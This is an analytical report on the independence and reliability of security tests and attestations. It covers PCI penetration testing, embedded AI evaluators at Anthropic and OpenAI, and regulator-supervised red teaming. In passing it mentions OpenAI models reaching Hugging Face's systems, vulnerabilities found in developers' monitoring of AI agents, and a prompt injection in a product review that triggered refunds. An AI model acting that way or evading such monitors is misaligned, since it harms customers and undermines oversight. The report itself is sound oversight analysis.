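CREST requires its members to have a complaints procedure that lets clients escalate complaints to CREST. This protects a client who feels cheated. But as with the scanning vendors, a client who got the easy pass it wanted will not complain, and the bank that relied on the pass does not know it has a reason to complain.

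### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers also choose their own evaluators. In 2026 a group of developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but each company still decides whom to admit and on what terms. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices for weeks or months at a time. Besides AI red teaming, these "embedded" evaluators may examine training records, the systems that monitor models inside the company, or the company's own reports on risk.

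The case for embedding evaluators is strongest when dangers arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems, because the problem began much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work and would gain from wider access, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

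In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR now had access similar to an employee's. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR's terms at Anthropic differ considerably from Apollo's at OpenAI.

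| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, much like an employee | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, within an agreed scope |
| Can the developer block a report because it is unfavourable? | No | No |
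| What the developer can have removed | Non-public information | Confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion |
| What the evaluator can say about removals | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions |

Both developers picked well-regarded evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls OpenAI's four evaluators good choices but criticises the terms. However, because developers choose their own evaluators, either could pick a lenient one next year. METR is working with both companies, which helps readers a little, because a developer that dropped METR while its rival kept it would have to explain why.

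The chosen evaluators do not all have the same job. Goodfire studies how models work internally and will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The work may be useful, but an outsider should give it less weight than an assessment written for the public.

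**Payment.** METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, so unlike a penetration testing firm, it has no fee to lose. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, but the companies give it significant free use of their models. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026.

Anthropic has a more ordinary commercial relationship with Accenture, the consulting company it named in September as its first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither existed yet.

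The fee may matter less than it seems because Accenture is so large. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's nearly $70 billion revenue in 2025. The bigger conflict is that Accenture is the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool and has built its own work around Claude, so it has reasons to want the public to trust Claude. Anthropic's own conditions for an evaluator include holding no shares in the company it evaluates and not depending on it financially or operationally, and Accenture fits the operational condition poorly.

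**Access.** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give evaluators employee-level access, as Anthropic already had. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme that followed as much more restrictive. Evaluators get the access that they and OpenAI agree each assessment needs. METR's first assessment, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to date. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the assessment will not cover other runs.

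Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a still narrower job. Its staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. The defence of this is the same as for a tightly scoped penetration test, that six weeks on one question may produce a better answer than six weeks on everything. But the scope can be too small to answer the question. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Apollo may be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect this.

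Apollo could say so because it had negotiated the right to. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency", the evaluator's ability to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Few penetration testers have a similar right. If our retailer bars its testers from the certificate service, they can record the refusal only in a report that the retailer owns.

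### Publishing a finding without its evidence

An evaluator may be free to publish its conclusions but not the reasons for them. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. However, Anthropic kept the right to redact and soon used it heavily.

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed, as far as possible, which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

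Anthropic's stated reason was that the removed information could help other AI developers move faster. That is plausible for a report on research methods, and people worried about AI risk might agree with keeping such information secret. But a company could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing, and readers cannot tell which happened here. They have to trust METR's statement that its conclusions still hold without the removed material. METR also says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the removals are an important loss for readers who might have interpreted it differently.

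OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, as Mowshowitz quotes it, also bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, for example, Apollo would have to find this in the logs or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

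There are legitimate reasons for such a rule, since engineers can be wrong about systems they do not run and may speak more freely if nobody will quote them. But it gives OpenAI the most control over the information least likely to appear in a document, and an evaluator is placed inside a company partly to hear that information.

### Whether METR can afford to displease a developer

METR has published criticism of Anthropic while working closely with it. In May, METR (2026) stated that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, then issued an updated review anticipating Anthropic's changes to the report. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but judged that they had plausibly already crossed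 Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

These are real criticisms, and a penetration tester who wrote them might lose the client. But METR agreed with Anthropic on the main point in November. It would be harder for an evaluator to report that a model was too dangerous to use when its release date was close and a great deal of money was at stake. METR has not published a disagreement of that kind with Anthropic.

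Gyges (2026) makes the sharpest criticism of the arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it has given. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss them.

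METR deserves credit for being open about these ties, but disclosing a conflict does not remove it. The ties would be hard to eliminate quickly because few people understand how leading AI models are trained, and most of them have worked at a developer or know people who do. OpenAI's protocol includes disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods" for evaluators, which would limit some of the problem but shrink an already small pool.

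A tester can lose access as well as money. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had shaped a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including its choice of which redactions to contest. METR wants access again next year, which is a milder version of the problem facing the firm that tests our retailer and wants its contract renewed. Funding a tester through donations removes the motive to keep a contract but not the motive to keep access.

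### Government institutes

Taxpayers pay for government institutes such as AISI, so these institutes depend even less on developers for money. They can also handle secrets that a developer would not show to a private evaluator. In its published account of the July incident, AISI named both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and described its own mistakes, which suggests that it can publish findings that embarrass everyone involved.

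But AISI has mostly tested models because developers agreed to let it, so it too could lose access. A government may also want AI companies to invest in its country, or prefer to keep quiet about a weakness that its own intelligence services find useful. AISI also helps fund METR, so the public and private evaluators are not wholly separate.

An institute with a legal right to enter could choose when to test and would not have to bargain over redactions with the company it was testing. Its choice of staff and methods would matter more, because a developer could not switch to another tester if the institute did its job badly.

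### Standards for AI evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has produced a standard, AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, access and freedom to report. AEF-1 is therefore closer to contract terms than to a CREST exam, and a developer could meet it while hiring someone who is not very good at breaking models.

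The standard is voluntary, so its effect depends on evaluators refusing work on worse terms. A few respected organisations could probably put pressure on developers by refusing together, because a developer gains little from hiring an unknown evaluator. Evaluators would find it harder to keep refusing if a law required every developer to have an evaluation and new firms appeared to meet the demand. Stanciuc noted in September that no settled standards existed for what embedded evaluators may see or must report, and the differences between the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements support this.

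Certifying evaluators' skill is harder still. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" the risk that humans lose control of AI. An auditor compares a company's claims with an accepted standard. In Cotra's view, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies do not yet make claims precise enough to verify. Evaluators of this risk do not yet have a settled method, whereas penetration testers have several to choose from but resist adopting a common one.

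Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR agreement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Evaluators with extensive access can still miss a problem they don't know how to look for.

People who test safeguards against misuse could sit an exam more easily. An examiner could give every candidate the same chatbot, with weaknesses the examiner already knew about, and count how many each found in two days. The card industry vets scanning vendors in roughly this way. The examiner would need to replace the chatbot's weaknesses for nearly every sitting, because new attacks appear every few months and candidates would share the old ones. AI red teaming does not yet seem to have a scheme with the standing of CHECK, although training companies sell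 certificates in it.

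## What the report and the attestation tell outsiders

A bank or a customer rarely watches a test, so it must judge it from a document. At our retailer, the testers' findings pass through several documents before they reach the bank, and the details that would worry the bank most tend to be left out early.

### From the tester's notes to the bank

Suppose that on the third day of this year's test, in October, a tester finds that an office laptop can connect to the till server. An engineer opened the firewall in March so that a supplier could repair a till, then forgot to close it. The server still accepts its default password. The tester logs in with it, reaches the payment database, reads one card number and stops. The tester also notes that the team barely looked at six of the twenty machines because it ran out of time.

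| Document | What a reader learns about the till server | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tester's notes | The whole route, with times, commands and failed attempts | Nothing yet |
| Full report | A high-severity finding, with the open firewall, the default password and the route to the database | Most failed attempts, and perhaps the six hurried machines |
| Retest report | The retailer has fixed the flaw | Why nobody noticed the open firewall for seven months |
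| Summary letter | The dates and scope of the test, and that no serious findings remain open | The finding itself |
| Report on compliance | The assessor's conclusion that the retailer meets the penetration testing requirement | Most of what the testers did |
| Attestation of compliance | The retailer meets requirement 11 | Any sign of how the test went |

The bank may receive both of the last two documents. A business customer will usually get only the attestation or the summary letter.

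Some of this is justified, because a bank with thousands of merchants can't read a hundred pages about each, and a list of unfixed flaws would help an intruder. But the retailer or someone it pays writes every document in the table, and neither gains by passing on bad news.

The PCI Security Standards Council's 2015 guidance has a checklist for judging a full report. It suggests that readers look for the testers' qualifications, evidence of their independence, how they and the client set the scope, and whether they tried to exploit each weakness. The council wrote the checklist for merchants, service providers and assessors, but a bank could also use it if it had the full report.

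Testing firms sell the summary letter as a separate item. Blaze's online listing offers a technical report, an executive summary, a retest, and a signed letter documenting the "assessment scope and completion". A letter that covers only scope and completion shows what was tested and that the test was finished, but not what it found.

Some companies share more. Anyone can download the 2023 and 2024 reports of Discourse, a forum software company, from its page *CDCK Inc. Penetration Testing Reports*. Discourse probably risks less than our retailer would, since its main product is open-source and attackers can already study the code. After fixing the flaws, our retailer could still show its bank the full report in confidence.

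### Who signs the PCI documents

| Document | Contents | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Report on compliance | The assessor's conclusion on each requirement, with the evidence behind it | The assessor writes it, and the signatures go on the attestation |
| Attestation of compliance | A short form describing the business, the systems assessed and the overall result | An executive of the assessed company, the lead assessor, and an officer of the assessor's firm |
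| Attestation of scan compliance | Whether the scan from the internet passed, how many machines it covered, and how many the client excluded | The client and the approved scanning vendor |

The penetration tester signs none of these. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's instructions, a merchant that assesses itself checks its own scope, fills in the questionnaire and the attestation, and submits both. If no assessor took part, only the merchant's own executive signs.

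HostedPCI's chief technology officer, the lead assessor and an officer of the assessor's firm signed the company's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Attestation of Compliance for Report on Compliance* (2026) on 15 April 2026. The form has three statements for the company to confirm: that the assessment followed the standard's instructions, that the documents fairly represent the results "in all material respects", and that the company will maintain its controls at all times. Verizon's interim checks suggest that many firms break the third promise within months.

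An attestation's description of the systems can be very brief. In 911 Software's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Attestation of Compliance for Report on Compliance*, the company had to describe the system components that could affect the security of card data. Its whole answer was: "Application and web servers along with database servers use for storage." Other parts of the form add some detail, but a customer could not tell from this answer what a penetration tester should have attacked.

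The scan is a weaker test than the penetration test, but its attestation is more informative in two ways. It expires after 90 days, and it shows how many machines the vendor found but did not scan because the client called them out of scope. A penetration tester could easily supply an expiry date and the same count, and the bank would then at least know to ask about the exclusions.

### The quality of the reports

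Even a bank that demanded the full report might be disappointed. When Knowles and colleagues asked people at British testing firms about their competitors' reports, one answered, "I've never seen any wow reports, but a lot of bad ones". The same people were satisfied with their own reports. Clients were more divided. One was "very impressed", while another described the typical report as "basically a Nessus output in PDF format", meaning a relabelled vulnerability scan.

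Smaller clients were the happiest with their reports, and larger clients, who tend to have more IT staff, saw the most variation. Small clients may have received better reports, perhaps because the smallest testing firms made a point of meeting clients in person. It seems at least as likely that small clients could not recognise a bad report, which would make client satisfaction a poor guide to quality.

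Clients most wanted to know why a flaw had arisen. Our retailer's underlying problem is that nobody reviews temporary firewall rules, and including this in the report would help the retailer prevent similar flaws. Only seven of the 32 people from testing firms said that their reports included any analysis of root causes. Testers complained that clients fixed individual flaws but not their causes, so similar flaws turned up the next year.

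Proofs of concept were also rare. These are commands or short scripts that let a client reproduce a flaw and check for itself whether a repair worked. Nine people said their reports contained them. Most firms offered a retest instead, usually for an extra fee. One tester called leaving them out a "business decision", since the firm normally has to produce them anyway for the retest.

Outsiders also have trouble comparing reports. Firms rated flaws on different scales, and testers disliked the most common scale because it scores each flaw separately. The open firewall and the default password might each get a medium score, although together they lead to the payment database. Clients found they could not compare one firm's results with another's, or sometimes even with their own results from the previous year.

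In 2016 CESG, the British government's information security agency, reviewed CHECK reports for quality and raised problems with the client or the testing firm. It also asked each firm once a year for two examples of work that best showed its technical ability. These examples would reveal a firm that could not write a good report, but a firm could submit two good reports even if its others were poor. Nobody audited CREST reports, though two people at testing firms thought CREST should. The National Cyber Security Centre absorbed CESG that October, so these practices may have changed since.

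### What a clean report hides

In 2008, the PCI Security Standards Council instructed firms to repeat the penetration test "until the test is clean." Its 2015 guidance describes a narrower retest of the exploitable flaws found in the first test. If the repairs take a long time or change the network substantially, the firm may need a new test.

Repairing flaws is the main benefit of a test, so a clean retest is good news. But the retest report can leave out how many flaws the testers first found, which is a clue to how many they missed. Suppose a tester finds 60% of the flaws on any network. The tester finds twelve at one retailer, which probably had about twenty, and three at another, which probably had about five. Both retailers repair these flaws and get a clean report, but the first probably has about eight flaws left and the second about two.

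In practice nobody knows the tester's success rate, and a low count of flaws may just mean that the tester made little effort. The PCI Security Standards Council warns that a tester who finds one instance of a flaw in a web application may not have found them all, because the same poor practice may have produced others. A retailer that patches only the page named in the report can pass the retest and still have the same flaw elsewhere.

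The council's outline for a retest report lists the original findings next to the results of the retest. A bank that saw such a report would know that the testers had reached the card database in October. But if banks punished merchants for such findings, merchants would look for testers who found less, as some British public bodies were said to narrow the scope of their tests under CHECK. A bank could avoid this by using the number of findings only to choose which merchants to check again sooner, not to decide whether a merchant passes.

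### Attestations with little or no testing behind them

Outsiders who rely on the documents described so far are assuming that somebody did the work. US regulators have accused two companies of issuing security or privacy seals without doing enough work to support them.

ControlScan sold seals that online shops displayed to reassure customers. The FTC (2010), the American consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had issued some with "little or no verification" of the shops' security. The seals showed the current date, but ControlScan reviewed some sites only weekly and others not at all after the first approval. Its founder agreed to give up $102,000. The FTC suspended a $750,000 judgment against the company because it could not pay. Neither settlement included an admission of wrongdoing.

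The second case involved TRUSTe, a respected privacy certifier. Bailey (2014) reports that the FTC accused it of leaving seals on websites and apps without carrying out the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe also settled. In both cases the seal implied a recent review, but shoppers could not check whether one had taken place.

The allegations against Delve are more recent and remain disputed. Delve is an American start-up whose software helps companies get through security audits. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that it quickly reached a valuation of $300 million. Most of the dispute concerns SOC 2, a report in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls.

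DeepDelver (2026), a pseudonymous former client of Delve, alleged in *Delve* that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without real checks. The evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the company being audited had described its own systems. One stock sentence appeared in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports.

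In 259 of those reports, which covered how well controls had worked over a period, the conclusions were identical. Apparently, none of the 259 clients had a security incident, a significant change in staff roles or a departing customer during that period. If each client independently had a 95% chance of going three months without a significant change in roles, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 590,000.

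DeepDelver's company had bought a package that included a 200-hour penetration test. According to DeepDelver, the test never took place because Delve told the company that an automated scan would be enough, but a public web page that Delve generated for the company listed a penetration test. Many prospective customers never looked at the company's security documents, but some of those who did asked for the penetration test report. The company lost several deals while it was stuck in these reviews.

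Delve denies faking anything. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that its platform provides draft reports, that licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final versions, and that standard templates naturally produce similar wording. This is a fair answer to the stock sentence, and it would also explain the early verdicts if the auditors replaced them after doing their own tests. The dispute therefore depends on what the auditors did before they signed. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) says that, if the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on attestations that do not reflect real testing.

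Both sides have a stake in the dispute. DeepDelver admits adopting policies that the company knew were inaccurate and keeping quiet when customers received false answers. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, writes that an attacker bought the service under false pretences and stole the data for a smear campaign. Kaushik also apologised to customers, admitted that Delve had fallen short of its own standard as it grew, and announced that it had dropped some audit firms and stopped any automation that touched the audits. Delve offered its customers free new audits and penetration tests. A company might do all this because the allegations were true, or because frightened customers were leaving. Inc. reports that several well-known clients announced moves to rival platforms.

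DeepDelver's account of those sales is useful to anyone who has to rely on a test, whether or not its claims about Delve are true. According to DeepDelver, asking for the penetration test report exposed the gap, which had not been evident from asking only whether a test had taken place.

### System cards and evaluators' summaries

The system card that a developer publishes with an AI model can run to more than a hundred pages, so it contains much more information than a PCI attestation does. But the developer writes it, and no assessor has to sign it. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards leave out methods. A card may also omit some of an outside tester's findings.

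If our retailer builds its shopping assistant on the model, the test results pass through more parties before they reach the insurer. The supplier's testers report to the supplier, which summarises their work in the system card. The retailer reads the card and tells its insurer that the model "has undergone extensive red teaming". From that statement, the insurer can't tell which version the testers attacked or whether anyone tried to obtain a refund.

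Outside evaluators sometimes publish their own accounts. METR issued summaries of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It also lists two exercises in which people attacked the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's systems and found "several" new vulnerabilities. Later, a METR employee and a colleague from another research group spent three weeks on OpenAI's systems and found "a number of" new vulnerabilities. Because METR reports how many people worked on each exercise, readers can see that a longer list for OpenAI, which had two testers instead of one, would not show that its monitoring was worse.

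METR also has a way to handle evidence that it is not allowed to publish. Its report on the risks from AI agents inside four companies opens with what it calls a redaction summary statement. In it, METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". If a company had removed something important, METR would have had to qualify the statement. Readers still cannot see the removed material, but they learn whether the conclusions depend on it.

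METR acknowledges that the statement has limits. METR decided for itself what counted as important, and it did not qualify the statement when companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Each company could also leave the exercise without anyone being told, at any point before it approved the release of its information. All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether a fifth began and withdrew. If companies with the worst results are the most likely to leave, the published results will make the industry look better than it is.

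METR could fix the last problem by naming every participant at the start. Some companies might then refuse to join, but anyone who asked could at least learn of the refusals.

Penetration testers could easily borrow the redaction statement. The testing firm could write in our retailer's summary letter that the retailer had removed one high-severity finding, since fixed, and that the firm's conclusions did not depend on anything else left out. The bank would learn that testers had found a serious flaw, but not how to exploit it.

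### Grades of assurance

Two attestations may look the same even if one is based on a day's work and the other on six months'. To make the difference visible, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for AI audits in January 2026, in a paper published through the nonprofit AVERI. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check a company continuously, with methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The level describes how much confidence the audit can justify, not how safe the AI is, so a dangerous model could receive a very thorough audit.

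The argument about compliance tests assumes that every pass is worth the same, and grades would weaken that assumption. In the earlier example, a thorough test costs the retailer $20,000 more than a relabelled scan, or $35,000 more if the retailer has to make repairs. A retailer that cares only about the pass will buy the thorough test if the higher grade is worth more than the extra cost. An insurer could make the grade worth that much by lowering premiums, and a large customer could do so by refusing to buy from anyone below a certain grade.

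As with the proposed levels of penetration testing, clients who want only a pass will buy the lowest grade that others accept, and may advertise it as proof of an independent audit. Somebody also has to check that an audit sold at the third level met that level's requirements.

Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which also sets the rules for SOC 2, has launched a certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems. An underwriter that has to pay when a certified product fails has a good reason to want strict tests. But if buyers check only that a certificate exists, as many apparently did with SOC 2, a weak audit will be as useful to the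 certificate's holder as a strong one.

### A model attestation for an AI test

The scope statement for our retailer's assistant described what the testers would examine. An attestation should also give the results, and the testers should write it. For the same test, it might look like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Product and version | The retailer's shopping assistant 3.2, on the supplier's model of 1 October 2026 |
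| Scope | Improper refunds, disclosure of customers' data, and abusive replies, in English and Spanish. The published scope statement lists what we left out. |
| Independence | The retailer chose us and paid us. We have sold it nothing else. |
| Access | Customer accounts, the assistant's written instructions, and two days with the retailer's own filters off. We could not examine the supplier's model directly. |
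| Effort | 160 hours by two testers from 12 to 23 October, and 50,000 automated attempts |
| Findings | High: an instruction hidden in a product review produced a refund in 31 of 1,000 tries. Medium: the assistant revealed another customer's order in 12 of 1,000 tries. Three low findings. |
| Fixes | On 4 November we made 1,000 new tries at each of the two main attacks, with varied wording. The refund attack never worked. The other worked twice, so the retailer has reduced that flaw but not removed it. The low findings remain open. |
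| Redactions | The retailer removed the wording of both attacks. It removed nothing important to our conclusions, which it had no power to change. |
| Expiry | 23 April 2027, or earlier if the model, instructions, filters, tools, languages or refund limit change |
| Signatures, 6 November 2026 | Our lead tester, for the results. The retailer's head of IT, for the statement that customers are using version 3.2. |

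The separate signatures matter because the testers cannot know which version the retailer's customers use, and the head of IT cannot vouch for the testers' work. The testers do not sign a PCI attestation at all. An attestation would be stronger if it came from an authority that had supervised the test.

The entry on fixes gives numbers because calling an attack "fixed" would overstate what the tests showed. If an attack fails 1,000 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since an attack that works that often has about a 5% chance of failing all 1,000 times. At that rate, a fraudster who made 5,000 attempts would get about 15 refunds, worth up to $1,500. The retailer might accept this risk, or limit how many refunds the assistant can issue in a day.

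The expiry date would cause the most trouble. The supplier updated its model on 9 November, so this attestation lapsed after three days. A retailer that pays for 160 hours of testing will want an attestation that lasts longer, and will press for a clause that exempts small updates. A better compromise would be a second, lower-grade attestation after each update, based on the automated attacks alone and stating that no person has tested the new version.

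The document covers three kinds of harm in two languages, so even on the day it was signed, it could not show that the assistant is safe. It gives no evidence about advice on weapons or about the same model in another company's product. An insurer also could not conclude from it that the assistant is worse than a rival with only one finding, because the rival's testers may have done much less work.

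The retailer's marketing department may also shorten the page to "independently tested", and most shoppers would see only that. The testing firm's contract could allow the retailer to mention the test only with a link to the full attestation. The retailer would probably agree if its competitors had to as well.

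## Tests designed and supervised by a regulator

Financial regulators have simultaneously changed several of the conditions that make compliance tests weak. They can order an important bank to undergo a threat-led penetration test, a red team exercise on live systems that imitates attackers known to target such banks. The bank still hires and pays the testers, but an authority follows the work from the first letter to the repairs. Because the test has no pass mark, the bank cannot pay testers for a passing result.

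### The British and European rules

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have used the Bank's scheme, CBEST, since 2014. According to the Bank's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulators may request a test as part of their normal supervision or after an incident, or a firm may ask for one itself and get their agreement.

The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar scheme, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming), in 2018. National authorities can choose whether to adopt its handbook, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). The legal duty to test comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), in force since July 2025. They copy TIBER-EU's method, so a bank that follows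 the handbook should meet most of its legal duties on testing.

The European rules cover banks whose failure could endanger the financial system, payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the last two years, the largest trading venues and insurers, and the institutions that settle trades. An authority can exempt a firm whose importance or technology does not justify a test, and can require tests of firms outside these groups.

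| | CBEST | DORA, for the large banks that the ECB supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | When the regulators ask | At least every three years, unless the ECB changes the interval |
| Scope | The regulators name the business services, and the firm proposes the systems behind them | The bank proposes the scope, and the authority approves it |
| Threat intelligence | An accredited outside company writes it | An outside company writes it, and the authority approves it |
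| Testers | The firm picks from an accredited list | The bank picks an outside firm, and the authority can block the choice |
| Who knows | A small control group | A small control team and the bank's management body |
| Length of attack | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks |
| Result | A repair plan that the regulators track | A repair plan, and an attestation that the test followed the rules |

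Smaller institutions under DORA may use their own staff as testers if the authority agrees, but they must hire outsiders for every third test.

### One test from the letter to the repairs

Suppose the bank that handles our retailer's card payments is large enough for the ECB to supervise directly. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), the test begins with a letter naming a test manager, an official who follows the work throughout.

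The bank has three months to choose a code name, send in a plan and appoint someone to lead its control team, the handful of senior people who run the test. The bank's security staff must not know about the test, because people who expect an attack watch more carefully than usual. If the staff find out, the bank has to tell the test manager, and the ECB may refuse to attest the test.

Within six months of the letter, the bank submits its scope. It must list every critical function and give a reason for each one it leaves out, for example why the test covers card payments and transfers but not mortgages. Its management body signs the scope document, and the authority decides whether the test would be effective. Our retailer never had to justify its exclusions to anyone who could make that decision.

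An outside intelligence company then spends about four weeks studying the bank as a criminal would. It looks for staff passwords for sale, web addresses that resemble the bank's, and details that employees have posted online. It proposes several attacks, and the head of the control team picks at least three. Between them, the attacks in the company's report must interrupt a service, alter data and steal data. Only one of the chosen attacks may be speculative. In our bank's three attacks, a gang might trick the help desk and halt card payments, a group might break into a software supplier and alter transfers, and a bribed employee might copy customer records.

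The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. In the second week, a tester calls the help desk, pretends to be an employee and gets a new password. By the sixth week, the testers cannot get beyond the office network, so the control team gives them a login to a server next to the payment system. Under the rules, this is a "leg-up". It serves the same purpose as one of Meer's zero-day cards, but the authority has approved the plan for using it, and the testers must report it. In the ninth week, the testers become able to change a transfer, which was one of the agreed targets, and stop there. A week later, a security analyst notices them. The control team, whose members would hear of any serious incident, keeps the alarm from spreading and suggests to the test manager how the test could continue in secret.

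When the attack ends, the bank tells its security staff what happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report. The security staff write one too, listing which steps they detected and the log entries that prove it. Within ten weeks of the attack ending, both teams replay it together and try ideas the testers had no chance to use.

After the authority accepts both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a remediation plan. For every finding, the plan must give the root cause, the repair, the people responsible and the risk of doing nothing. According to the British interviews, ordinary test reports rarely include root causes.

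If the bank uses all its allowed time and the steps without a deadline take nine weeks, the whole process lasts 65 weeks. Our retailer's yearly test takes five days plus the retest.

The authority then issues its attestation. According to the European Commission, this must give the dates, the functions in scope, any of those functions that were not tested, the length of the attack and the documents the authority examined. It need not include findings. A customer who read it would learn that the bank had undergone a proper test, but not that the testers had been able to alter transfers. The attestation mainly serves authorities in other countries, which can accept the test instead of ordering their own.

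### How much depends on the supervisor

In a compliance test, a tester can use a tidy report to conceal careless work. In a supervised test, the test manager sees the plan, hears from the testers every week, and can compare their report with the one from the security staff. This is probably the most important difference from PCI DSS, because the party that relies on the test watches it take place. Both schemes still keep sensitive technical details out of the authority's copies, so an official can follow how an attack went but may not be able to check each command.

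The bank also has reasons to want a mild result, since a long list of findings means expensive repairs and a worried supervisor. The European Commission encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank during the test, but the bank's supervisors still receive the remediation plan. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* lists ways a firm might interfere: leaving out weak systems, warning the defenders, altering the reports or putting pressure on the testers. Testers who suspect any of this must tell the regulator, though they could lose the client by doing so.

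The supervisor has a smaller role in a second British scheme, STAR-FS (Simulated Targeted Attack & Response for the Finance Sector), introduced in 2024. The method is much the same and testers need the same qualifications, but the firm can start the test itself and manages it throughout. The table draws on the Bank of England's *STAR-FS UK Implementation Guide* (2024) and its reporting template, the *STAR-FS Regulator Summary* (2024).

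| | CBEST | STAR-FS |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator receives | The reports, including drafts | Executive summaries and the remediation plan |
| If the firm disputes a finding | It raises the matter with the regulator | It can add caveats before the regulator sees the report |
| If testers suspect manipulation by the firm | They tell the regulator | They tell CREST |
| Review of how well the firm detected the attack | Required, and the firm cannot vet it first | Optional |

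A firm that wants to find its weaknesses loses little under STAR-FS, since it gets similar testers and a similar attack. But one that mainly wants to impress its supervisor has more room to do so, because it writes the caveats and the supervisor reads a summary without seeing the drafts. The two schemes therefore suit the two kinds of buyer in the argument about weak tests, though a regulator can't easily tell in advance which kind a firm is.

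The British regulators may count a STAR-FS test towards their supervision if the firm tells them about it, lets them comment on the scope and sends them the remediation plan. The ECB does not count a voluntary test towards a bank's legal duty, even if the test follows the TIBER-EU handbook.

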